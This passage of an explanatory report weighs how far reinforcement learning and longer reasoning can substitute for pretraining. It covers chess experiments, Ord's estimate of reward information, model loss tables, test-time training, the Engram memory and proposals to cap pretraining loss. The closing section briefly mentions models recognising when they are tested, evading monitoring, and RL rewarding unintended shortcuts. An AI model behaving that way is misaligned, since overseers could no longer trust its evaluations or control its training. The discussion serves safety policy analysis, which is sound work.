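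A team at Nvidia published a reply the following month. Its method, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), trains a small model for much longer than was usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which the developers reset from time to time so that the model can keep changing. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains in pass@k were largest where the starting model was weakest, and small or absent on some of the mathematics it already did well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the base model if the training problems follow a planned curriculum.

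A model that repeatedly fails a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. With a 1% chance per attempt, a model fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time, and this will happen on some problems in any large test. The ProRL model also started from a small model that had already learned from R1's answers, so the experiment compares two stages of post-training rather than RL with pretraining alone. Still, a model that goes from no successes in hundreds of attempts to frequent success has gained an ability that a practical number of samples could not have supplied.

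Yue's and Nvidia's results are compatible. RL can only reward answers that the model produces, so a short run on problems it sometimes solves will mostly make those solutions more frequent. Over a longer run on varied problems, the model can build on its early successes and reach solutions that were once too unlikely to appear.

### Trading pretraining against RL in chess

The comparisons so far keep the base model fixed. To find out how much RL can make up for weaker pretraining, researchers have to vary both, which is too expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead.

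The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to a billion weights to predict moves in chess games that people had played online. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, so the chain of thought consisted of chess moves instead of words. Finally, they trained four of the ten model sizes by RL on puzzles with a single best line of play. A model got a reward of 1 if all its moves were right and 0 otherwise. The tests used 1,480 other puzzles at five levels of difficulty.

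Pretraining loss predicted very well how many puzzles a model would solve after RL. Over the range of RL compute that they tested, the results roughly fitted

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $R$ is pass@1 after RL, $L$ is the pretraining loss, and $C$ is the amount of RL compute. The function $f$ gives the score at a reference amount of RL, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and is higher for models with lower loss. The function $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, which depends on the number of weights, $N$, and especially on the number of pretraining tokens, $T$. Models with more pretraining therefore scored higher after the same amount of RL and also improved faster with more of it.

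RL strengthened the connection between pretraining and performance. The absolute rank correlation between loss and score rose from 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL considered to 0.99 at the largest. If RL could easily teach a weak base model whatever it lacked, differences between base models should have mattered less with more RL.

A weaker base model could still catch up with more RL. If it is six points behind and gains three points from each tenfold increase in RL, it would need 100 times as much RL to match the better model's current score. However, the formula describes only the part of the curve where scores keep rising. The 20-million-weight models were the only size with enough data to estimate where the curve would flatten, and their estimated ceiling also depended on pretraining loss. This supports the strong form of the claim, but the models were very small and none of the runs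 reached the ceiling.

As the compute budget for the 20-million-weight model grew, the share that went to RL in the best runs rose from 5% to 32%. With a small budget, stopping pretraining early to leave more compute for RL didn't help, because the model was too weak for RL to build on. With a larger budget, additional pretraining brought diminishing returns. Using their fitted formula, Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. These figures may be very different for language models, which have far more varied training text and RL tasks that take more resources to run.

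These shares are for solving a puzzle on the first attempt. RL hardly changed the larger models' pass@16, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining raised it. That agrees with the crossing in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Shen and colleagues also looked at the probability of each legal move, which explains the pattern in more detail. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already favoured, which partly cancelled out the gains.

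A model that gives a move a probability just under 5% has about a 90% chance of finding it at least once in 45 attempts. RL can therefore make such a move more likely without teaching the model anything its earlier version could never have produced. RL also improved the quality of the moves that models considered more than it improved how far ahead they looked. Even after RL, they had trouble finding lines of play longer than five moves.

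The team repeated part of the experiment with a billion-weight language model and mathematical text, saving 14 versions of the model at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Versions with lower loss again did better after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

AlphaZero's success through self-play shows that some abilities don't require pretraining. Shen and colleagues explain why language models can't yet learn this way. There are vastly more possible texts than chess moves, so a model with random weights would almost never produce an answer that earns a reward, and RL for language models therefore has to start from a model that sometimes succeeds.

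### How much information a reward carries

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a more general reason to doubt that RL could replace pretraining. During pretraining, a model can learn from every token, because it predicts the token and then sees the right one. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are partly predictable, so Ord estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each one during most of pretraining.

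In RL with pass-or-fail rewards, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, and its May 2025 version about 23,000, so the model gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. A long programming task might take a million tokens, for at most one bit. Ord concludes that the shift from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per unit of compute by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

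OpenAI measured a loss of 0.91 nats for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code. That is 1.3 bits per token, less than half of Ord's estimate for pretraining. Even with this lower figure, the gap between pretraining and RL on long tasks would be enormous.

These figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn, and it may learn less. Ord also stresses that the value of information varies. A pass-or-fail result is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas much of what a model could learn from the internet is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Developers can also make rewards more informative, for example by scoring partial success. Fine-tuning on R1's answers gives the model a correct next token at every step, which may be one reason it widened coverage where RL did not.

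A few bits can also be enough to select an ability that a model already has. Picking one approach out of a million takes only about 20 bits, but learning facts takes many more. Ten million pass-or-fail attempts provide at most 10 million bits, enough to learn about 1.2 million birthdays if every reward were maximally informative and used only for that purpose. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens offers about 30 trillion bits at Ord's rate. RL can therefore greatly improve a model that has already stored the knowledge it needs, but it would be far too slow for teaching a model chemistry from nothing.

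This argument is weaker for skills that follow from a few rules, as AlphaZero's did. A language model practising mathematics with a proof checker is in a similar position. It mostly lacks practice at finding proofs, which RL can supply.

Ord tries to explain how RL can be both successful and inefficient by distinguishing depth from breadth. RL can greatly improve a model on the tasks it trains on, but may do little for others. DeepMind's early game-playing programs, for example, became superhuman at individual Atari games, but learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. Ord therefore expects that as companies rely more on RL, a better score on one benchmark will be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities. Epoch AI found that progress didn't accelerate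 on unusual coding tasks, which RL had not concentrated on. This fits Ord's prediction, though it comes from only one benchmark.

He wrote this in October 2025, when the base models behind OpenAI's main releases had barely improved for two years. Their loss fell quickly in 2026, so the shift from pretraining to RL that worried him has at least partly reversed.

### Frontier models with equal pretraining

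Kaplan's post of December 2026 allows a comparison among some of the most capable models of their time. The table combines the losses and index scores that 机器之心 reports from it with Epoch AI's public scores for the same models. (The two companies measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company are comparable in that column.)

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index (AECI) | Epoch AI's index (ECI) |
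|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the same AECI scores for the OpenAI models. Anthropic tested the Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones, but this can't explain the differences between models from the same company. Epoch AI's scores show the same pattern.

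The three Claude models improved by more than 10 points on Epoch AI's scale without measurable improvement in pretraining loss. Most of the gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three that could write a long chain of thought before answering. For comparison, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, at 150.

GPT-4.5 and o3 are a harder case for the strong form of the claim. GPT-4.5 had the better base model by 0.026 nats per token, but o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index and more than 9 points higher on Epoch AI's, where the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. RL and longer reasoning more than made up for o3's weaker pretraining, at least on the abilities these indexes measure. GPT-4.5 would presumably have improved too with the same RL and longer reasoning. If so, a better base model is still an advantage, but a developer with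 a slightly worse one can overcome that advantage.

Two base models with equal loss can still differ, since one may have learned more about mathematics and the other more about history. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 avoid this problem because they started from the same pretrained weights. V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index. R1 came out less than four weeks later and scored 139.7. Apart from errors in the scores, the whole difference must come from further training and longer answers.

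In 2026, loss and capability moved together much more closely at Anthropic. Between June and November, the loss of its best models, including an unreleased one, fell from 0.250 to 0.225, and the AECI rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an internal model from August scored 175.8, lower than the 177.4 of Opus 5.5, released in September, even though the internal model had a lower loss. And from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the AECI rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Loss predicts the general capability level of these models well, but later training can reverse the order of two models with similar losses.

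The timing of progress is another clue to what RL adds. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 a year among models without separate reasoning. A late-2026 LessWrong comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, while Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. The pseudonymous commenter suggests that both accelerations came from large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, RL may speed up progress only once at each company. The explanation is plausible but hard to test from outside, since Anthropic's pretraining loss also began to fall faster around that time.

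### Better answers or longer ones

Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from its predecessor in its weights and in the length of its outputs. In October 2025, Ord used Epoch AI's benchmark data to try to separate the effects of these two differences. He assumed that Anthropic had trained 3.7 from Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Kaplan's figures, published more than a year later, partly support this assumption, because they show the same pretraining loss for both models.

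Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote at different settings. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. He then extended the line to the number of tokens that Claude 3.6 Sonnet wrote. The gap between the line and the older model's score is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

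| Test | Gain at equal length, in percentage points | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had earlier attributed about half the gain to each source. They compared the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off, and counted the difference as the effect of RL. But even without thinking, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so this difference includes some of the benefit of longer answers, which Ord's method corrects for.

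The straight line can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%, and a different curve would change the shares somewhat. The analysis also covers only one pair of models, from a time when RL runs were much smaller than they are now. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that inference scaling explains most recent progress. One way to check is to compare growth in the length of tasks that models can complete with growth in the cost of completing them. If cost grew much faster than task length, the progress would be coming from greater use of computation.

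Ord's shares show how much of the improvement users have to pay for each time they ask a question. They don't estimate what longer answers could do without RL. RL taught the model to use chains of thought up to 30 times as long, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet would probably have gained much less from the same number of tokens. The 28-point gain on MATH therefore needed both the changed weights and the longer answers, and can't be attributed to either alone.

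### Nineteen open models

Ivanov measured how fast models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. He fitted a formula to the 19 open reasoning models whose base-model losses he had calculated:

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient $b$ measures how much the index changes with pretraining loss, and $c$ measures how much it rises each year among models with equal loss. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. Ivanov found that $c$ was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best score among open models rose by 13.3 points a year, so $c$ was 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

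Roughly half of the progress among open models thus came without any improvement in pretraining loss, which is strong evidence that RL and reasoning are more than minor additions to pretraining. The other half came with lower losses. This is evidence that pretraining still mattered a great deal when many people had stopped paying attention to it.

The 6.9 points include everything that improved over time apart from pretraining loss. RL and longer answers are probably the largest part, but better fine-tuning data and training on a stronger model's answers would also count. If some open-model developers trained on answers from leading closed models, part of the gain at fixed loss would come from another company's pretraining. The regression can't separate these sources.

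Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Their best score has risen by 16.6 points a year, according to the Epoch AI figure he cites, which is faster than for open models. If closed models also gained 6.9 points a year at fixed loss, the share would be 42%, but there is no particular reason to expect that they did. Their developers may do more RL, and none of them has published losses for enough models to repeat the analysis. He also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. Other restrictions on the data, such as using only one developer's models, could change the estimate more, but 52% was within the margin of error of every alternative estimate.

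### How far RL can make up for a weaker base

The strong form of the claim is hard to maintain as a general statement after o3, but a narrower version is still defensible. The difference between the base models of o3 and GPT-4.5 was small compared with the 0.14 nats between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody has shown that RL could make up for a difference that large. The chess models' results suggest that the amount of RL needed would rise steeply with the size of the difference. The case for pretraining is even stronger for obscure facts, because rewards carry so little information. On Li's test of such facts, o3 did no better than GPT-4.1, despite its additional RL.

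RL's success doesn't count against the weak form, because RL is a form of training. All the gains of o3, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including those that Ord attributes to longer answers, came from models whose weights RL had changed.

The closest thing to a counterexample to the claim that training still matters comes from Yue and colleagues, who found that a base model solved fewer problems than its RL version when each had a few attempts, but more when each had hundreds. In programming, where good tests can pick out the right answer, a developer could in principle skip the RL run and sample the base model many times instead. But this works only for problems that the base model already solves at least once every few hundred attempts, and it can solve those because of pretraining.

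## What follows for the design of future systems

A developer who expects a model to make many attempts at each question can plan for that before pretraining. Even if pretraining compute stays the same, the best model size and amount of training text change.

### Pretraining for a planned amount of inference

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It says that about 20 tokens of text per weight gives the lowest pretraining loss, but it ignores what the model will cost to run. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, include that cost. They look for the number of weights $N$, training tokens $D$ and attempts per question $k$ that solve

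$$\min_{N,D,k} L(N,D,k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \quad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the training budget and $C_{\text{inf}}$ the inference budget for each token of an answer. $L$ is the average negative logarithm of pass@k over a set of problems, which they approximate as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

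with constants fitted to about a hundred small models. Doubling $N$ shrinks the term with $A$. But it also halves the text that the training budget covers and halves the attempts that the inference budget covers, so the other two terms grow. The Chinchilla rule already balances weights against text. Adding the cost of attempts makes the best model smaller.

The table compares two models with the same budgets, $2.56 \times 10^{19}$ operations for training and $2 \times 10^9$ for inference. In the test, LAMBADA, a model has to predict the last word of a passage. The values in the middle three rows follow from the budgets.

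| | Model near the Chinchilla rule | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 455 million | 37 million |
| Training tokens | 9.4 billion | 115 billion |
| Training tokens per weight | 21 | 3,100 |
| Attempts per question | 2 | 27 |
| Pass@k | 27.3% | 49.9% |

The smaller model did better on all eight tests, although on some both models scored close to zero. These scores measure coverage, so matching them in practice would require a way to pick the right answer out of 27. The smaller models stayed ahead after fine-tuning on three of the tests, but fine-tuning somewhat lowered the recommended ratio of text to weights. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, and nobody has tested the recipe at the scale of a commercial model.

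Both models in the table took the same amount of compute to train, so the result doesn't support less pretraining. Applying it at larger scales would also create two problems. Under the Chinchilla rule, $10^{25}$ operations would train a model with about 290 billion weights on 5.8 trillion tokens of text. With a hundred times as many tokens per weight, the same compute would train a model with 29 billion weights on 58 trillion tokens. The smaller model could store only about a tenth as many facts, and its developer would have to find ten times as much text. There is a hint of the storage problem in the test results, where the best model for simple factual recall had 84 million weights and the best for simple reasoning had 37 million.

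### Better data and better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report that leading models are already trained on up to 100 times as much text per weight as the Chinchilla rule advises. Developers do this to make RL and everyday use cheaper. With so much training text, its quality matters a great deal.

Patel and Han compared the gains from newer training text and model designs with the gains from more compute. They collected one public model design and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations using up to $10^{19}$ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Comparing losses would have been misleading because the models learned from different text. At the largest compute budget, the newer text helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the newer designs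 helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they matched about a 44-fold increase.

The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, with a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han caution that research on model design mattered more than experiments with small training runs can show, because much of its value lay in making very large runs possible. Careful filtering of training text may also help small models more than large ones, because small models have little capacity to waste on useless text. A large model has spare capacity, and strict filtering could leave so little text that it would have to be trained on the same pages dozens of times.

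It is also unclear whether text written by models can extend the supply of training text once developers have used most of the web. If it can't, the main source of these gains will run out, since sorting a fixed collection can improve it only so much. Generated text is most promising where a model can improve on its first attempt, as search allows it to do.

### Training on the results of search

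AlphaZero shows how a program can store the results of search in its weights. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win. The program then searches ahead, mainly through moves that the network rates highly, and arrives at revised probabilities $\pi_a$. It chooses a move from these, continues the game against itself, and records the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

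$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

The second term has the same form as pretraining loss, but the target comes from the program's own search instead of a human writer. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, and search raises it to 60%. Training moves the network towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess and can look further ahead. This fits Jones's experiments with Hex, in which more training reduced the search needed.

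A language model can learn from its own reasoning in a similar way. It writes many chains of thought for each problem, a checker keeps those that reach the right answer, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. The improved model then attempts harder problems. Say a model succeeds 1% of the time, and so needs 100 attempts on average to solve a problem. If training on its solutions raises its success rate on similar problems to 50%, it will need only two attempts on average, and later users won't have to repeat the developer's long search.

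Developers can also train a smaller model on a reasoning model's chains of thought, as DeepSeek did with R1's. The smaller model then learns from solutions it might never have found by itself, which probably explains why distillation widened coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

A faulty checker limits what repeated rounds can achieve. In the earlier example, a model writes a correct program 20% of the time and a faulty one that passes the tests 5% of the time. If the developer keeps every program that passes, 80% of the training examples will be correct. A model that imitated them perfectly would write correct programs 80% of the time and faulty ones that pass 20% of the time. Every program would pass, so another round with the same tests wouldn't improve it, and the remaining mistakes would be in its weights. Go doesn't have this problem, because the rules always identify the winner.

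Other limits depend on what the model has to store. The checker can identify which of a model's answers is right, but if the checker has no information about Maria's birthday, no amount of search will put the date into the weights. Some calculations are also hard to compress. No matter how much a model trained on repeated squaring, for example, it would probably still have to write out the steps.

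Long projects are harder still, because they provide little feedback along the way. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, a 2026 interview, Pachocki observes that even when a year-long problem has a clear criterion for success, what to do on the first day is a very open question. He sees the same difficulty in fields such as medicine and law, where answers are hard to check. A model therefore has to learn to evaluate partial progress, much as AlphaZero's $v$ estimates the outcome of an unfinished game. Pachocki expects pretraining to help, because a model trained on a lot of text can recognize, to some extent, good unfinished work.

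Using search this way makes the training and inference budgets harder to separate. If a company uses an enormous amount of compute for reasoning and then trains on the results, that reasoning has become part of training.

### Changing the weights during use

A model could also go on learning after its release. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trains on a long document as it reads. A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so it gets slower as the document grows. The paper's model compares each new token with only the last 8,000 or so, and has to store anything useful from earlier pages in its weights.

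It does this by predicting each token of the document, just as in pretraining, and updating its weights after every thousand tokens or so:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ are the weights before batch $i$, $b$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A 128,000-token document leads to about 128 updates. To protect what the model learned in pretraining, the updates change only some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers, and each of those layers also has a fixed block.

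Applying these updates to an ordinary model doesn't work well. In a small demonstration, they barely improved the predictions of a model with no other memory of earlier tokens. Tandon and colleagues therefore changed the original training too. They treated each training text as if it were a new document, let the model update itself as it processed the text, and measured its loss along the way. They then adjusted the starting weights, $W_0$, to minimize that loss. After this training had taught it how to learn during use, the same small model did almost as well as one that could look back at all earlier tokens.

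The team also trained full models with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens. These models benefited from the extra text in longer documents as much as a standard transformer did. According to NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, the models ran 2.7 times as fast as the transformer with 128,000 tokens of context and 35 times as fast with 2 million. But the special preparation made training on short texts 3.4 times slower, at least with the current software.

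The comparison relies on average loss, in which details such as an invoice number on page three count for little. Compression discards many such details. NVIDIA compares test-time training to a person's memory and retrieval to a notepad, and expects retrieval to remain useful when exact details matter. Test-time training on each user's documents also requires the server to keep a separate copy of the changed weights for each user, whereas users can normally share one copy of a model's weights.

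Test-time training also affects how much pretraining a developer should do. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck tested two models, TRM and VARC, on ARC puzzles, combining five pretraining budgets with four test-time budgets. Showing either model more examples at test time improved its score in every comparison, typically by 5 or 6 percentage points. More pretraining helped less reliably. Raising it from 40 million to 130 million examples helped TRM in all eight comparisons, but helped VARC in only four.

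TRM, a tiny looped model with 7 million weights, runs through its layers hundreds of times, yet it depended more on pretraining than the other model did. Plenty of computation at inference didn't remove its need for pretraining. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but the larger ones suggest that the best amount of pretraining depends on both the type of model and the training that follows.

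### Learning from experience

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways for a model to learn a series of new tasks without forgetting the old ones, which is harder than reading one document. It uses Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. Two methods left the weights unchanged and improved the model's written instructions or notes. Four changed all the weights through fine-tuning or RL. The other two compressed material into a small added component or into temporary changes to the weights.

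In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. Rewriting the instructions produced quick gains. One such method improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage because the new instructions had replaced the old ones. Only one method finished with all three scores at least as high as at the start. It fine-tuned the model on each new task while using the previous version as a teacher, which discouraged large changes.

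That caution became a disadvantage when facts changed. Another experiment used facts that had changed between four versions of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026. The model had to learn the new facts and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. Methods that used a teacher had trouble replacing outdated facts, presumably because the teacher's own knowledge was outdated. RL updated facts most effectively but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

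The compression methods made the model more efficient but hardly helped it learn new tasks. One of them was unlikely to help because it discards its changes after every input. On tasks where the model's actions changed a web application, both notes and fine-tuning improved on the original model, although success still declined as the tasks grew longer.

These results favour changing the weights when a model has to acquire several new skills, but they come from a small model with its reasoning switched off, which may be unusually bad at using notes. Pachocki expects much more from learning in context. In the interview, he says he is a little confused by the recent excitement about continual learning, because GPT-3 was already exciting for its ability to learn from its context. He thinks developers should use RL to improve this ability. For a company with its own data, he thinks putting examples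 and instructions in the context can teach a model with less data than RL needs, and he doubts that most companies should build their own RL systems.

His proposal keeps the weights fixed after release but doesn't reduce the need for training beforehand. He believes scaling up pretraining and RL has produced most of the progress so far in learning from context. Tandon and colleagues reached a similar position with a model that learns during use, since it could do so only after its original training had prepared it to.

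### More computation or more storage

In a standard transformer, the same layers store facts and work out answers, so adding weights usually means adding computation, and vice versa. Newer designs can add one without much of the other. Looped models add computation without adding weights, which Zhu and colleagues found helps models combine facts but not store more of them. Lookup memories add weights with hardly any extra computation.

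*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory of this kind called Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. Many names and set phrases span several tokens. When a standard model processes "Carnegie Mellon University", it uses several early layers to identify the words as one name. Engram instead uses the last few tokens to calculate an address in a very large table and fetches a list of numbers stored there. Training adjusts these numbers along with the model's other weights.

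The same few words can mean different things, and unrelated phrases sometimes share an address. The model therefore compares what it fetched with its current reading of the whole context, and calculates a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\tilde{h} \cdot \tilde{k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ represents the context and $\tilde{k}$ the fetched entry, both rescaled to a standard size. The length of each list is $d$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the entry doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to zero and the entry has little effect.

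Cheng and colleagues then tested how large the table should be. They started with a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. They kept the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed, and moved some of the unused capacity from experts to the table. The model performed best when the table got 20–25% of that capacity. In a model with about 10 billion weights, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving the table much more made the model worse because it lost too much of its ability to compute.

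They also trained a 27-billion-weight version and compared it with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size and computing cost.

| Test | What it mainly requires | Gain from Engram, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge and reasoning | 3.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 1.8 |
| BBH | general reasoning | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | science reasoning | 3.7 |
| HumanEval | programming | 3.0 |
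| MATH | mathematics | 2.4 |

Surprisingly, adding a memory table improved general reasoning more than it improved MMLU scores. Measurements inside the model suggest that because the table handled familiar phrases, the early layers no longer had to reconstruct them, which left more layers for other work. Without the table, storage had apparently taken up layers that the model could have used for reasoning.

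The model can calculate which entries it needs from Engram's table as soon as it receives the tokens, so the table can sit in a server's ordinary memory instead of on the expensive chip. A table with 100 billion weights slowed the model by less than 3%. This makes Engram attractive for something like Karpathy's reasoning core, which could stay small on the chip and still use a large store of knowledge in the server's memory.

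Engram is much less flexible than a search engine, though. Its address depends only on the last few tokens, so it can recognise "Carnegie Mellon University" but can't look up the answer to a question about the university. Developers can't correct an outdated fact by editing an entry, because the entries are lists of numbers that people can't interpret. The table's contents also have to be learned in pretraining, so a lookup memory reduces the computation needed to use stored knowledge but doesn't replace the training that puts it there.

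### Limits on pretraining loss

Whether reasoning can replace training also matters for attempts to slow AI development by limiting pretraining loss. If nothing could make up for a weaker base model, such a limit would eventually cap the capability of any system built on one. But if RL and reasoning can, companies could keep improving their models without crossing the limit.

Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit to staying within a given limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit. He expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as losses approach 0.68–0.70, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

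Loss has an advantage over training compute, the measure that many earlier proposals used, because a limit on loss would count any improvement in prediction, whatever produced it. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, according to a post quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase. A limit on compute would have missed the 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured.

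Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which would make Anthropic appear closer to any fixed limit than it was. Measuring bits per byte on a shared set of private texts would solve most of the problem, if the companies trusted someone to run the test.

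oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect gains from RL. Developers can change the measured loss through how they set up training or format the test. And a limit on loss could push companies towards RL, which might be more dangerous than what they would have done otherwise. One possible reason is that RL rewards whatever scores well, including shortcuts the developers didn't intend.

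Some of the designs above would make a limit on loss unreliable even without RL. At a given training budget, the Chinchilla rule gives roughly the lowest possible loss, so the small models that Roberts and colleagues recommend have a higher loss than the larger ones they outperform. Under a limit on loss, the small models would count as less advanced. Test-time training poses a similar problem. Tandon and colleagues choose starting weights for how well the model predicts after it has begun to update itself, so an inspector who tested only the starting weights could underestimate the model.

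Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, raise a more basic doubt. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further RL and other later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build even smarter ones without crossing the limit. They offer this as a judgement rather than a result, but AI research suits RL better than most work because many experiments produce a score that a program can check. If they are right, the strong form of the claim might still hold for knowledge of obscure facts, but it would fail for AI research, the ability that matters most to a slowdown.

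Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining methods, because they worry that companies could otherwise keep discovering better methods while a limit was in force, without using them. A company could then quickly make up most of the lost ground if the limit ended or the company broke it.

Even so, they support the proposal, because a limit would delay progress and the companies could add other measures later. The length of the delay is uncertain. Ivanov estimates from open models that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the same pattern holds for the leading closed models. The slowdown would be smaller if companies moved the resources they saved into RL, but it might grow over time if the chess experiments are a guide, since each further gain there took about ten times as much RL as the one before.

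Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its actions and how a company divides its computing power. These measures would cover gains from RL and inference-time reasoning that pretraining loss misses. But most of them describe models that already exist, whereas a company can measure pretraining loss before RL makes the model more capable.
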